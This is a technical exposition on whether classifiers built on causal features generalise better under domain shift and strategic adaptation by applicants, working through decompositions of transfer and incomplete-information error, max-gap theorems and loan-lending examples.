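Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, describe the same choice as a trade-off between two biases. Let S be the features a predictor uses. Write Ŷ⁰ for the best predictor on the source data, where training takes place, and Ŷ¹ for the best predictor on the target data, where the predictions have to work. Then

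$$\underbrace{\hat{Y}^1_{\text{all}}-\hat{Y}^0_{S}}_{\text{total bias}} = \underbrace{(\hat{Y}^1_{S}-\hat{Y}^0_{S})}_{\text{transfer bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat{Y}^1_{\text{all}}-\hat{Y}^1_{S})}_{\text{incomplete information bias}}.$$

The transfer bias comes from using a relation that has since changed. The incomplete information bias comes from ignoring features that would still have been informative in the target data if the learner had known how they relate to the label there.

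In the linear example, someone who knew about the shift would predict X_c + (X_s − d)/2. The causal predictor has no transfer bias. Its incomplete information bias is (X_s − d)/2, which has a mean square of 0.5 whatever d is. For the all-features predictor it is the other way round: the incomplete information bias is zero, and the transfer bias is −d/2, with a mean square of d²/4. Adding the 0.5 that nobody can avoid gives the two errors from before, 1 and 0.5 + d²/4. One bias is a fixed price and the other depends on the shift, which is why neither predictor wins everywhere. (Góis and colleagues derive a related split for the cross-entropy loss after adaptation.)

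Magliacane and colleagues tested a method that searches for an invariant set of features and makes no prediction if it can't find one. They generated 200 random linear models and compared the method with ordinary feature selection on the 121 where it made a prediction. Its advantage grew with the size of the intervention. When the target data closely resembled the source data, it had no advantage and seemed to do worse. On measurements from mice with single genes knocked out, it made no prediction in 170 of 1,000 cases and performed about as well as ordinary selection in the rest, though there were only about ten mice per knockout.

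Rojas-Carulla and colleagues report similarly mixed results. They also show that an invariant predictor can do better on average, not only in the worst case. In their model, an extra feature is an effect of Y whose strength varies at random from task to task. If the strength averages zero, the feature is as likely to mislead as to help, and a predictor trained on all the pooled data with every feature never has a lower expected error on a new task than the invariant predictor. If the feature is related to Y in the same direction in most tasks, the invariant predictor is guaranteed an advantage only when the tasks differ enough.

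Rojas-Carulla and colleagues tested the invariant method on yeast genes, using single gene deletions, which are drastic interventions, as test cases. The method made fewer severe mistakes than pooling when the deleted gene was correlated with the target gene but did not cause it. On a dataset of school results, the two methods did equally well, which the researchers attributed to small differences between the tasks.

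### A test on 16 real tasks

The main evidence against relying on causal features comes from Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (NeurIPS 2024). The first version was titled *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*.

Nastl and Hardt used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains (distinct populations or settings), so they could train a model in some domains and test it in another. They sorted the features by hand after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features whose effect on the outcome is plausible but uncertain, or for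 which causation might run both ways. They classed features as anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly causes them.

In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are defined by race. The causal features include education, sex and past smoking. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and may gain weight from insulin. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal. The causal group is often very small. For hospital mortality, it has 5 of the 7,491 features, while the arguably causal group has 1,445.

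For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of learning methods and selected models on data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new one. Models that used arguably causal features came in between, up to error bars. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain. Specialised causal methods, which try to learn invariant relations from several domains, typically did no better than standard models restricted to causal or arguably causal features. The results held when Nastl and Hardt moved single features from one group to another.

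They do not claim to have refuted the theory. The minimax result assumes that the features include all direct causes of Y and that the new domain differs only by interventions on the features. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold in data of this kind. Their simulations confirm that causal features perform better only after a strong shift. But they put the burden of proof on advocates of causal methods, who should produce real benchmark datasets on which these methods succeed.

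Mild shifts could explain why the all-features models were more accurate. In the linear example, the all-features predictor has the smaller error for every d below 1.41. But Nastl and Hardt also compared how much accuracy each model lost in the new domain, and the causal models did no better, which is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the linear example, the causal predictor loses no accuracy when X_s shifts, so it loses less than the all-features predictor even when its error is larger. The new domains may have contained more people whose outcomes are hard to predict from the causes, which would lower a causal model's accuracy even under perfect invariance. Or the distribution of Y given the "causal" features may have changed.

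Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue for the second explanation. They re-examined Nastl and Hardt's plots of concept shift (a change in the relation between a feature and the outcome) for three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all-features models. Many features labelled causal or arguably causal, such as place of birth and race in the income prediction task, had the largest shifts, while many non-causal features had almost none. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden variables, and that Nastl and Hardt's study mostly shows the assumptions failing.

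This diagnosis seems right, with one reservation. If the plots measure each feature separately, a feature can show concept shift even if it is a cause and no relevant variable is hidden. For instance, the relation between age and insurance coverage could differ between two states because incomes differ, and it might be the same in both once we account for income.

Machlanski and colleagues also object that Nastl and Hardt did not check whether their causal features were stable before using them. In their view, a fair test would have included only features for which invariance holds. But a bank choosing its features, like Nastl and Hardt, has expert opinion about causes and no outcomes yet from the population it will face. If a feature counts as causal only once it has proved stable, then "causal features generalise" is true almost by definition and is little help to the bank.

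To show that causal features can predict better, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome whose relation to the non-causal features has strength s = 1 in training and s = −1 in the test. The causal predictor did better than the all-features predictor after this reversal and worse without it. If the causal and non-causal features are uncorrelated, a smaller change is enough. The all-features predictor's extra error is then proportional to (s − 1)² and the causal predictor's to s², so the causal predictor does better when s is below one half.

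These results may only partly apply to a bank whose applicants know its rule, because the shifts in the 16 tasks are between places and populations. Responses to a published rule differ from those shifts in ways that mostly favour causal features. High blood pressure is a useful sign of diabetes in many populations, partly because nobody acquires it to get a diagnosis. But an applicant may buy a diploma because the bank rewards diplomas, so the features whose meaning changes are those that carry the most weight in the rule and are easiest to acquire.

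Two populations can also differ in hidden causes such as wealth, health care or local employment, and any of these can change the distribution of Y given X_c. When applicants respond to a rule, their hidden circumstances stay the same, so the distribution doesn't change under the conditions set out earlier. However, a limited budget may keep the shift too small for the causal classifier to catch up in accuracy. A direct test would need data on similar applicants from before and after a lender published its rule, which the 16 tasks don't include.

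## The two errors that decide which classifier does better

A lender that charges risky borrowers more interest needs a probability of repayment for each applicant, rather than a yes-or-no prediction. For such forecasts, Góis and colleagues analyse the cross-entropy loss in the stochastic version of their model, where income and background determine only the probability of repayment, g(x_c, u).

### Splitting the loss

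The analysis compares two forecasters from the same family, either causal or all-features. The first, f̂, has the lowest cross-entropy on the old data, and the bank deploys it. Agents with budget δ respond to f̂, and the second forecaster, f̂\*_δ, has the lowest cross-entropy on the resulting data. The bank would like to have f̂\*_δ from the start, but it sees the adapted data only after deploying f̂.

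If the true probability is g and the forecast is f, the expected cross-entropy is

$$-g\log f-(1-g)\log(1-f) = H(g)+\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,f).$$

H(g) is the entropy, −g log g − (1−g) log(1−g), which is the loss of a forecaster who knows g. KL(g‖f), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from forecasting f instead. If an applicant repays with probability 90%, a forecast of 90% has an expected loss of 0.325 and a forecast of 50% has one of 0.693, so the divergence is 0.368. (These figures use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is 0.693 nats.)

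Lemma 5.1 applies this identity to f̂, then adds and subtracts the divergence from g to f̂\*_δ. Averaged over the adapted population, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f,\delta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\hat f^*_\delta)\big]}_{\text{incomplete-information error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\hat f)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\hat f^*_\delta)\big]}_{\text{transfer error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(g)\big]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

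The entropy is the uncertainty that remains when income and background are both known, from events such as an illness or a lost job. The incomplete-information error is the added error from not seeing the background, and refitting on the adapted data wouldn't remove it. The transfer error is the error that refitting would remove. It can't be negative, because f̂\*_δ is by definition the best forecaster in its family on those data.

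The benchmark in the earlier split by Magliacane and colleagues was the best predictor that uses all *observed* features. Here the benchmark is the best predictor that also uses U, and both classifiers normally do worse than it.

A variant of the diploma example gives numbers for all three terms. Every applicant earns 35 and can't change that. Half are graduates, and 80% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates have family wealth. Applicants with family wealth now repay with probability 90% and the others with probability 10%, so past repayment rates are 74% for graduates and 26% for non-graduates. The bank lends when its forecast is at least 50%, and diplomas are cheap enough for everyone to buy. If the bank uses education, all the non-graduates buy one. If it ignores education, it forecasts 50% for everybody, so they all get loans without needing to buy a diploma.

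| Forecaster | Entropy | Incomplete information | Transfer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, before and after | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.693 |
| All-features, before | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0 | 0.573 |
| All-features, after | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.131 | 0.824 |

The diplomas raise the all-features bank's log loss by 0.251 in total. Refitting would lower its forecast for diploma holders from 74% to 50% and remove 0.131 of that increase. It would not remove the other 0.120, because a diploma that everyone has gives no information about family wealth.

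If only some of the non-graduates buy diplomas, the bank loses proportionally less, and the two classifiers break even when about 48% do. In general, the all-features classifier does better as long as its transfer error is smaller than the information about U that it still gets from X_s. (Entropy can also differ a little, because the two rules may lead people to different incomes.)

### Why only one of them has a transfer error

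Horowitz and Rosenfeld showed that, under the independence assumption, the repayment rate at each income doesn't change when people adapt to a causal rule. That rate is the best causal forecast, so the best causal forecaster is the same before and after adaptation. The two divergences in the transfer error are therefore equal, which makes the error zero.

This argument holds only under invariance, which fails if X_c and U are dependent. In the earlier example, the success rate at x_c = 1 fell from 80% to 50% as people moved there. A forecast that stays at 80% has a transfer error of 0.22 nats at that point, even though x_c is a cause.

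It also needs a model family that contains the exact repayment rate E[Y|X_c]. This condition can fail even in a simple case. If background is a yes-or-no variable and repayment follows a different sigmoid in income for each value, the average repayment rate is a mixture of two sigmoids, which is not a sigmoid. Ordinary logistic regression on income fits a single sigmoid, and the best one depends on where most people's incomes lie, so the regression can have some transfer error.

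The same split holds if the bank's old data come from applicants who had already adapted to an earlier rule, but with a smaller budget. Góis and colleagues conclude that the causal classifier keeps its advantage here too.

For the all-features classifier, the best forecast changes as soon as agents change what X_s reveals about U. By Theorem 5.2, its loss after adaptation has no general upper bound. Suppose that graduates used to repay at a rate q and non-graduates at 1 − q, and that all the non-graduates then buy diplomas. The bank now forecasts q for everyone, but only half of them repay, so the loss is the average of −log q and −log(1−q). This loss rises from 0.82 for q = 74%, as in the table, to 2.31 for q = 99% and 3.45 for q = 99.9%, so a spurious feature that predicted better on the old data does more damage once everyone can have it.

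### What the guarantee is worth

Theorem 5.2 shows that the causal classifier's loss is at most the entropy of U plus the entropy that remains in Y. In the proof, the incomplete-information error equals the conditional mutual information I(Y;U|X_c), which measures how much knowing U would reduce the uncertainty about Y once X_c is known. This can't exceed the entropy of U. In the diploma example, the bound is 0.693 + 0.325 = 1.018 nats, while the actual loss is 0.693 nats.

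Góis and colleagues bound the terms separately, but there is no need to, because the terms add up exactly:

$$H(Y\mid X_c,U)+I(Y;U\mid X_c)=H(Y\mid X_c).$$

The loss of the causal classifier is the uncertainty about Y that remains given X_c, measured on the adapted data. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is at most one bit. A bank that ignores every feature and always forecasts 50% has a loss of exactly one bit, whatever the applicants do, so the theorem's upper bound is no better than the loss from an uninformed forecast.

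The theorem relies on a stronger property, which the coin lacks. A causal forecaster that was optimal on the old data is still the best causal forecaster on the adapted data, even if the bank never anticipated the shift. The coin's constant forecast of 50% is also causal, so it can't do better and will usually do worse. If half the adapted applicants have incomes at which 90% repay and the other half have incomes at which 10% do, the optimal causal forecaster's loss is 0.325 and the coin's is still 0.693.

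"Best" here means best on the data that the deployed forecaster itself produces. As with any stable rule, another one might still have a lower performative risk. The causal loss can also change even when the transfer error is zero. If someone moves from an income at which 20% of people repay to one at which 50% do, the expected loss on his forecast rises from 0.50 to 0.69, although the forecast is correct at both incomes.

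The bank may find it hard to predict which classifier will have the smaller loss, because that depends on the trade-off between the two biases and, as *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation* (2021) points out, the source data alone don't identify either of them. In strategic classification, though, much of the missing information is about how agents behave. Suppose an applicant moves from income x_c and education x_s to x_c′ and x_s′. His background hasn't changed, and his *old* education is still the best evidence of it. In the causal graph assumed here, his probability of repaying is therefore the old all-features forecast at (x_c′, x_s), which combines his new income with his old education. Horowitz and Rosenfeld's learning algorithm uses this substitution to estimate how outcomes will change.

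So a bank that knew the budget and the costs could estimate either classifier's loss from its old records, as long as those records cover the new incomes. Most banks presumably don't know what applicants would spend to get a loan. For them, a causal forecaster that is still the best of its family without that knowledge is more useful than an upper bound of one bit.

### Applicants who stop at the threshold

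An appendix to the paper by Góis and colleagues makes the unbounded transfer error more concrete. A cautious bank lends only if the forecast is at least τ, which may be well above one half. If features can change by any small amount, an applicant who adapts stops where his forecast is exactly τ. If a share ḡ of the applicants who moved repay, their average loss is

$$-\bar g\log\tau-(1-\bar g)\log(1-\tau).$$

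Suppose 60% of them repay, because many bought education that did not improve their ability to repay. With the causal classifier, those who move arrive at an income where the repayment rate is τ, and by invariance a share τ of them repay. The classifier's loss on them is then the entropy of τ.

| Threshold τ | All-features, 60% repay | Causal, a share τ repays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
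| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.999 | 2.76 | 0.01 |

Each additional nine in the threshold adds about 0.92 nats to the all-features loss. But 40% of these borrowers default in every row of that column, so a bank that only counts wrong decisions does equally badly at every threshold. The growing loss matters to a bank that uses the predicted probability itself, for example one that sets aside reserves for one default in a hundred and gets forty.

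At τ = 0.5, applicants who move to the threshold have a loss of 0.69 however many of them repay, since a forecast of 50% always gives a loss of one bit. Applicants who don't move keep their old features and repayment rates. If f̂ was optimal on the old data, their average loss at any set of features is an entropy, so it is also at most one bit. With continuous features and a threshold of one half, the paper's default, the all-features classifier therefore has the same one-bit ceiling as the causal one. Its loss rose above that ceiling, to 0.82, in the diploma example because applicants either have a diploma or don't, and getting one took the forecast from 26% past the threshold to 74%. For a higher threshold, the ceiling is −log(1−τ), or 2.30 at τ = 0.9. No single ceiling covers all banks and all populations, as Theorem 5.2 shows, but a particular bank can often calculate its own.

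Góis and colleagues also argue that the transfer error of those who moved diverges as the threshold τ approaches 1 whenever ḡ is below 1. This is true if ḡ stays fixed as τ rises. But suppose family wealth multiplies an applicant's odds of repaying by a fixed factor, as in the model they simulate. An optimal forecast averages over people with and without family wealth at the same income, so an applicant's true odds are at least the forecast odds divided by that factor.

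Suppose the factor is 10. An applicant with a forecast of 99% has forecast odds of 99 to 1 and true odds of at least 9.9 to 1, so his probability of repaying is at least 91%. A stricter threshold now lowers the upper bound on the loss among those who moved, from 0.43 at τ = 0.99 to 0.07 at τ = 0.999.

The loss grows as in the table only if background matters so much that, at the same income, poor applicants remain bad risks while rich ones are nearly certain to repay, or if the fitted model gives X_s too much weight. Logistic regression might well do so, because its forecast keeps rising with X_s even though the most we can learn from X_s is that the applicant has family wealth.

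### Simulations with cheap and expensive features

Góis and colleagues tested the trade-off on simulated data. U was binary, X_c was normally distributed, and X_s was a multiple of U plus normal noise. The repayment score was a weighted sum of X_c and U, and the sigmoid of that score gave the probability of a positive outcome. They fitted logistic regressions with and without X_s on the original data, let the agents respond, and then refitted the models on the adapted data to separate the two errors.

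In one set of simulations, U had an influence only when X_c was in a band just below zero. The width of this band, called the max-gap, is the distance an agent at its lower edge must move to leave it. The causal classifier had the lower cross-entropy when both the budget and the max-gap were large enough.

The experiment was motivated by the idea that limiting the influence of U should help the causal classifier by reducing its incomplete-information error, and this result does not quite fit that idea. A likely explanation is that with a narrow band, X_s adds little to prediction, so both regressions give it little weight and perform alike. With a wide band, the all-features regression relies more on X_s, so its accuracy can fall further when people adapt.

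Larger budgets alone did not always produce much transfer error, because agents could spend them on X_c. Another set of simulations therefore varied the costs of the two features:

$$c(x,x')=\sqrt{\mu_s(x_s'-x_s)^2+\mu_c(x_c'-x_c)^2}.$$

For a linear rule with weights w_s and w_c, agents reach the threshold with the least effort by changing X_s and X_c in the ratio w_s/μ_s to w_c/μ_c. If the rule weights both equally and μ_s is a hundredth of μ_c, agents change X_s a hundred times as much as X_c. Agents can therefore respond mostly by gaming even when the rule gives X_s a small weight.

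When X_s was much easier to change, the all-features classifier did significantly worse than the causal one. Most of the gap was transfer error. The all-features classifier's incomplete-information error also rose, because X_s had become a poor sign of U, as in the diploma example. When X_c was much easier to change, agents mostly left X_s alone and both classifiers had almost no transfer error. The all-features classifier then did slightly better because it used the information in X_s. Differences in entropy were around a thousandth and didn't affect which classifier did better.

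If a bank doesn't know which feature is easier to change, the asymmetry favours the causal classifier, because the bank risks a small loss to avoid a large one. The size of the gap depends on the parameters and is harder to state in general. At the default threshold of one half, every agent who moves contributes exactly 0.69 nats to the deployed classifier's loss, so these simulations can't show an error that grows without limit.

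Góis and colleagues repeated the experiments with applicants from a public credit risk dataset. They used income as the causal feature and age as the spurious one, and generated the rest. U was 1 with a probability that rose with age, and the outcome depended on income and U as before. The width of the band and the costs followed the same pattern.

Only the distributions of income and age are real in this test. OpenML's *Credit-Risk-Dataset* (2022), which appears to be a copy of the data, also records whether each loan ended in default. But real outcomes wouldn't have helped, because nobody knows how the same person would have repaid with a different income. Age is a slightly awkward choice, since an applicant can lie about his age but can't pay to become older.

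Age may also violate the independence assumption. U depends on age in the generated data, so if older applicants tend to earn more, income and U are correlated and the causal classifier is no longer guaranteed zero transfer error. If so, the causal classifier kept its advantage despite a mild violation of the assumptions, which is somewhat encouraging for banks whose data won't satisfy them exactly either.

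## When a causal classifier makes no errors after adaptation

In the deterministic version of the model, income and background (U) together determine whether an applicant repays. Theorem 4.6 in Góis et al. shows that if agents can move far enough, some causal classifier makes no errors after adaptation, even though the institution never sees U.

Suppose applicants repay when income + 10U ≥ 40, where U is 1 for people with family wealth and 0 for everyone else. A bank that accepts incomes of 40 and above wrongly refuses everyone with family wealth who earns between 30 and 40. If the budget is 10 instead of 5, everyone who earns between 30 and 40 raises their income to 40, gets a loan and repays it. Those with family wealth would have repaid anyway, and the others repay because they now earn 40. The bank refuses only people who earn less than 30, all of whom would default. It still can't tell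 who has family wealth, but nobody is left at an income where family wealth determines whether they repay.

### The ambiguous region and the max-gap

A value of X_c is ambiguous if the outcome at that value depends on the hidden variable. Formally, the hidden variable has two possible values u and u′ with y_sco(x_c, u) ≥ 0 and y_sco(x_c, u′) < 0. In the loan example, the ambiguous region runs from 30 up to, but not including, 40. Everyone at 40 or above repays, and nobody below 30 does.

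The max-gap is the furthest that anyone in the region must move to reach the upper boundary:

$$\text{max-gap} = \max_{u}\;\max_{x\in\partial_u}\;\min_{x'\in\partial_{\text{upp}}}\;\lVert x'-x\rVert_p .$$

Here ∂_u is the set of points where the score is zero for people with hidden circumstances u, and ∂_upp is the upper boundary. In the loan example, the two zero points are 30 and 40, so the max-gap is 10.

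With several causal features, the max-gap also depends on how the costs of changing them combine. Suppose savings count as much as income, so that people repay when income + savings + 10U ≥ 40. Someone at the bottom of the ambiguous region has to raise income + savings by 10. If the costs add up (the L₁ norm), this takes 10 units of effort. If cost is straight-line distance (L₂), he adds 5 to each feature, which takes about 7.1. If only the larger change counts (L∞), the same changes take 5.

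### The theorem and its proof

Góis and colleagues assume the following:

- X_c and U fix the outcome, with no further randomness.
- The score is continuous in X_c, and each causal feature has one good direction (more income, say, or less debt) in which the score never falls, whatever the value of U.
- A change of limited size can take any ambiguous point to one where the outcome is positive for every U.
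- The cost of changing features is an L_p norm, the family of distances to which L₁, L₂ and L∞ belong.
- Agents know the rule and respond to it optimally.

Then there is a finite number e and a causal classifier h_c for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}\big(h_c(\Delta_{h_c}(x;\delta)),\,y(\Delta_{h_c}(x;\delta),u)\big)\big]=0\qquad\text{for every }\delta\ge e.$$

Here e is the max-gap, and h_c accepts an agent exactly when the agent's causal features are on or above the upper boundary. The proof is by cases, based on where an agent starts.

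1. Some agents are already on or above the boundary. The institution accepts them, they have no reason to move, and their outcome is positive whatever their U.
2. Agents in the ambiguous region get a refusal at first. The boundary is no further away than the max-gap, so they can afford to reach it. They stop there, and their outcome at that point is positive.
3. Agents below the region either can afford to reach the boundary, in which case the same thing happens, or stay where they are. If they stay, the institution refuses them and their outcome is negative for every U.

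This argument works under weaker assumptions than the theorem's. Accepting someone is never a mistake, because the accepted region contains only sure positives, however they got there. Rejecting someone could be a mistake only in the ambiguous region, which everyone leaves. The argument therefore holds for any cost function, whether or not it is an L_p norm, as long as each ambiguous agent can reach the accepted region at a cost below δ. Continuity is still useful because it ensures that there is a lowest-cost acceptable point to move to.

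The steps also don't depend on how common each value of U is. The invariance of P(Y|X_c) required that X_c and U be independent and that hidden circumstances not affect who moves, but neither condition is necessary here. If people with higher incomes more often have family wealth, everyone with an income of 40 still repays. A recession that wipes out many families' savings would also cause no errors, provided that an income of 40 is still enough for people without savings to repay.

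### A worked example

An appendix to the paper works through a population in which X_c is uniform on [−1, 1], U is a fair coin, X_s is uniform on [−1+U, 1+U], and

$$Y = 1 \text{ exactly when } X_c + 0.5\,U \ge 0.$$

Agents with U = 0 need X_c ≥ 0 for a positive outcome, and agents with U = 1 need only X_c ≥ −0.5. The ambiguous region runs from −0.5 to 0, and the max-gap is 0.5. With cost measured in the L₁ norm and a budget of 0.5, the theorem's rule is to accept agents with X_c ≥ 0.

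| Rule: accept when | Error before adaptation | Error after, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| X_c ≥ 0 | 12.5% | 0% |
| X_c ≥ −0.5 | 12.5% | 25% |
| X_c ≥ −0.138 − 0.224 X_s | 7.7% | 16.2% |

The third rule is the linear rule with the fewest errors before adaptation, which Góis and colleagues found by searching a grid of weights. They report that its error after adaptation is 16.2% and that the first rule's is zero. The other figures follow from the areas of the regions where each rule is wrong.

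The second rule is as causal as the first, but it ends up worse than the rule that uses X_s. Every agent who starts below −0.5 can reach −0.5, so the institution accepts the whole population. This includes the agents with U = 0 and X_c below 0, who make up a quarter of the population and all have a negative outcome. The threshold therefore matters as much as the choice of features.

Past data don't help in choosing the threshold, because every threshold between −0.5 and 0 has the same 12.5% error before adaptation. In other cases, the wrong threshold can even have a lower error on past data. If U were 1 for 70% of agents, the rule X_c ≥ −0.5 would have an error of 7.5% before adaptation, against 17.5% for X_c ≥ 0. After adaptation, X_c ≥ −0.5 would have an error of 15% and X_c ≥ 0 would have none.

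Setting the threshold slightly too low also causes far more errors than setting it slightly too high, because all the newcomers with U = 0 then stop just short of a positive outcome. With a budget of 0.5 and the original fair coin, a threshold of −0.01 gives an error of 12.75%, compared with 0.25% for a threshold of 0.01.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (Attias, Blum and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in a model without a hidden variable. In its example, applicants who score at least θ on a hiring test will succeed at the job, and applicants can raise their real skill by up to r. Any cutoff between θ and θ + r then gives zero error, because everyone the employer hires is qualified and everyone who was already qualified can reach the cutoff. An estimate of θ can therefore be too high by up to r without causing errors. In ordinary learning problems, by contrast, a learner needs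 at least about 1/ε examples to bring the error down to ε, so no finite amount of data brings it to zero.

By the same reasoning, thresholds from 0 to δ − 0.5 are error-free for the population with the hidden coin. The hidden variable uses up 0.5 of the budget, and the rest is the institution's margin for error. At δ = 0.5 the threshold must be exactly 0, while at δ = 0.6 it can be anything from 0 to 0.1.

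For choosing a classifier from data, *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) recommends the smallest acceptance region consistent with the training examples, at least when some of them are negative. The bank can't apply this directly, because the lowest income at which it has seen anyone repay is around 30, the wrong end of the ambiguous region. It should instead set its threshold at the next income in its records above the highest at which anyone defaulted. With enough records, this will be slightly above 40, and a budget slightly above 10 makes up for the difference.

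Attias and colleagues also tested cautious models on three real datasets and one synthetic one, letting the agents a model had rejected improve by a limited amount. Models with a heavier penalty for false positives sometimes started with higher error rates, but those rates fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as the agents were allowed to improve more.

Corollary 4.7 of Góis and colleagues extends the theorem to cross-entropy. The forecaster in their proof assigns a probability of 1 on or above the upper boundary and 0 everywhere else. After adaptation every forecast is correct, so the loss is zero. Forecasts this certain can have a very large loss if the budget falls even slightly short. At δ = 0.49, only 0.25% of agents in the worked example get the wrong decision, but the forecaster gave them a probability of 0 of a positive outcome, so its average loss is infinite.

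A safer forecaster gives 50% throughout the ambiguous region, which is the true rate there, and the institution accepts only people whose forecast is above a strict threshold, such as 90%. The decisions are all the same, and the forecaster's loss at δ = 0.49 is about 0.0035 nats. This is the best causal forecaster on the old data, so an institution that already has it doesn't need to train a new one.

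### Budgets smaller than the max-gap

If the budget is smaller than the max-gap, the theorem doesn't apply, and Góis and colleagues use the same population to see what happens. The causal rule X_c ≥ 0 then makes only one kind of error. Agents with U = 1 who start between −0.5 and −δ have a positive outcome but can't afford to reach 0. Their share of the population is

$$\frac{1-2\delta}{8}.$$

For budgets from 0.2 up to one third, Góis and colleagues found that the best linear rule does use X_s. It accepts when X_c ≥ aX_s + b, with a = −√(1/12 − δ²/2) and b = δ − 1/6. Adding up its false positives and false negatives gives an error rate of

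$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}-\frac{\delta^2}{2}}.$$

| Budget δ | Causal rule | Best linear rule with X_s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 0.30 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 1/3 | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The two error rates both equal 1/24 at δ = 1/3. From there on, no linear rule in the grid search does better than the causal one, although the max-gap is 0.5.

No agent changes X_s in this example, even with a larger budget. The best rule gives X_s at most about a quarter of the weight of X_c, so under the L₁ norm an agent does best to spend all his effort on X_c. X_s therefore predicts U as well as it did before agents adapted, and faking of X_s can't explain why the causal rule catches up.

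The causal rule catches up as the budget grows because lowering the threshold causes more errors and prevents fewer. The rule with X_s sets a lower threshold for agents with high X_s, most of whom have U = 1. Some agents with U = 0 also have a fairly high X_s, so their threshold is below 0. Those who can reach it stop there and become false positives, and a larger budget increases their number. It also lets more agents with U = 1 reach 0 without a lower threshold.

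Góis and colleagues describe the change at one third as a sudden switch from a spurious classifier to a causal one. A direct calculation, which the paper doesn't include, shows that the switch need not be sudden. For budgets between 1/3 and 1/2, the rule

$$X_c \ge s\,(1-X_s),\qquad 0\le s\le 0.5-\delta,$$

has exactly the same error as the causal rule. Its threshold is never below 0 for agents with U = 0, so it accepts nobody wrongly. For agents with U = 1, X_s is symmetric around 1, and the rule is stricter with half of them by as much as it is more lenient with the other half. At δ = 1/3 the largest allowed s is 1/6, which gives the best spurious rule from the table. An institution could therefore reduce the weight on X_s gradually, from 1/6 to nothing, as the budget rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

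Above the max-gap, too, a non-causal rule can do as well as the causal one. At δ = 0.6, the rule X_c ≥ 0.1(1 − X_s) also makes no errors under L₁ cost. Its threshold is at least 0 for everyone with U = 0 and at most 0.1 for everyone with U = 1, which agents starting from −0.5 can just reach. The theorem shows only that a causal rule is among the best, not that all the best rules are causal.

For δ between 1/3 and 1/2, the causal rule is the best only among *linear* rules. In this population, only agents with U = 1 start with X_s above 1. At δ = 0.4, suppose the institution accepts anyone with X_c ≥ 0 and also anyone with X_c ≥ −0.1 and X_s ≥ 1.2. An agent with U = 0 would have to raise X_s by at least 0.2 to reduce the required increase in X_c by at most 0.1, so he won't try. This rule lowers the error from 2.5% to about 1.4%.

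All these rules can use X_s safely because changing it is never the least costly way to be accepted. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) gives an algorithm that makes a related comparison for two features, one that agents can improve and one that they can only game. Its first candidate is a rule that encourages gaming but has a higher threshold to compensate. The other candidates have weights proportional to the costs of changing the two features, so gaming costs at least as much as improving. The algorithm chooses the rule with the highest value of true positives minus false positives.

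### Why a larger budget does no harm

Raising a threshold to compensate for gaming works only if the institution knows how far people can move. Suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread uniformly between 0 and 10, those who start at 5 or above are good borrowers, and changing a score doesn't change whether someone repays. If people can raise their scores by up to 2 points, a threshold of 7 makes no errors, because only those who started at 5 or above can reach it. If they can move 3 points, people who started between 4 and 5 also get loans and default, so the error is 10%. If they can move only 1 point, the bank turns away good borrowers who started between 5 and 6, and the error is again 10%.

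The threshold of 40 in the loan example doesn't depend on the budget in this way. With a budget of 15 instead of 10, people who earned between 25 and 30 also raise their income to 40, and they repay like everyone else there. Extra effort turns correct refusals into correct acceptances. The bank needs to know only that the budget is at least 10. (A budget of 5 would still cause errors, since people with family wealth who earn between 30 and 35 couldn't reach the threshold.)

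*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows how much error a wrong guess about the cost function can cause when outcomes are fixed. For any two different cost functions from a broad class, and any ε up to one half, there is a population where each cost function has a linear rule with no errors, but every rule that is perfect under the first has an error of ε under the second. Doubling the cost of every change has the same effect as halving the budget, so the result also covers wrong guesses about the budget.

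That theorem uses a worst-case population, chosen to exploit the particular mistake about the cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld respond by looking for the rule with the smallest worst-case error over a set of plausible costs. When people really improve and the ambiguous region is small enough, an institution can avoid that search, because the same causal rule makes no errors under any cost that lets the ambiguous agents reach the boundary.

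### Simulations

To test the theorem, Góis and colleagues generated X_c, X_s and U as in their cross-entropy simulations, but the weighted sum of X_c and U fully determined the outcome. The cost of adapting was straight-line distance. The usual gradient methods don't work when agents best-respond, so they tried a grid of linear rules, let the agents respond to each, and kept the rule with the fewest errors.

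In the first experiment they repeated this search for a range of budgets, averaging the weights over three datasets of 20,000 agents each. The best rule's weight on X_s fell as the budget grew until the rule was purely causal. In the worked example, some rules with weight on X_s made no errors. That can't happen here, because X_s contains normal noise, which has no upper limit. However small the weight on X_s, a few agents with U = 0 have an X_s so high that the rule accepts them even though their X_c is too low.

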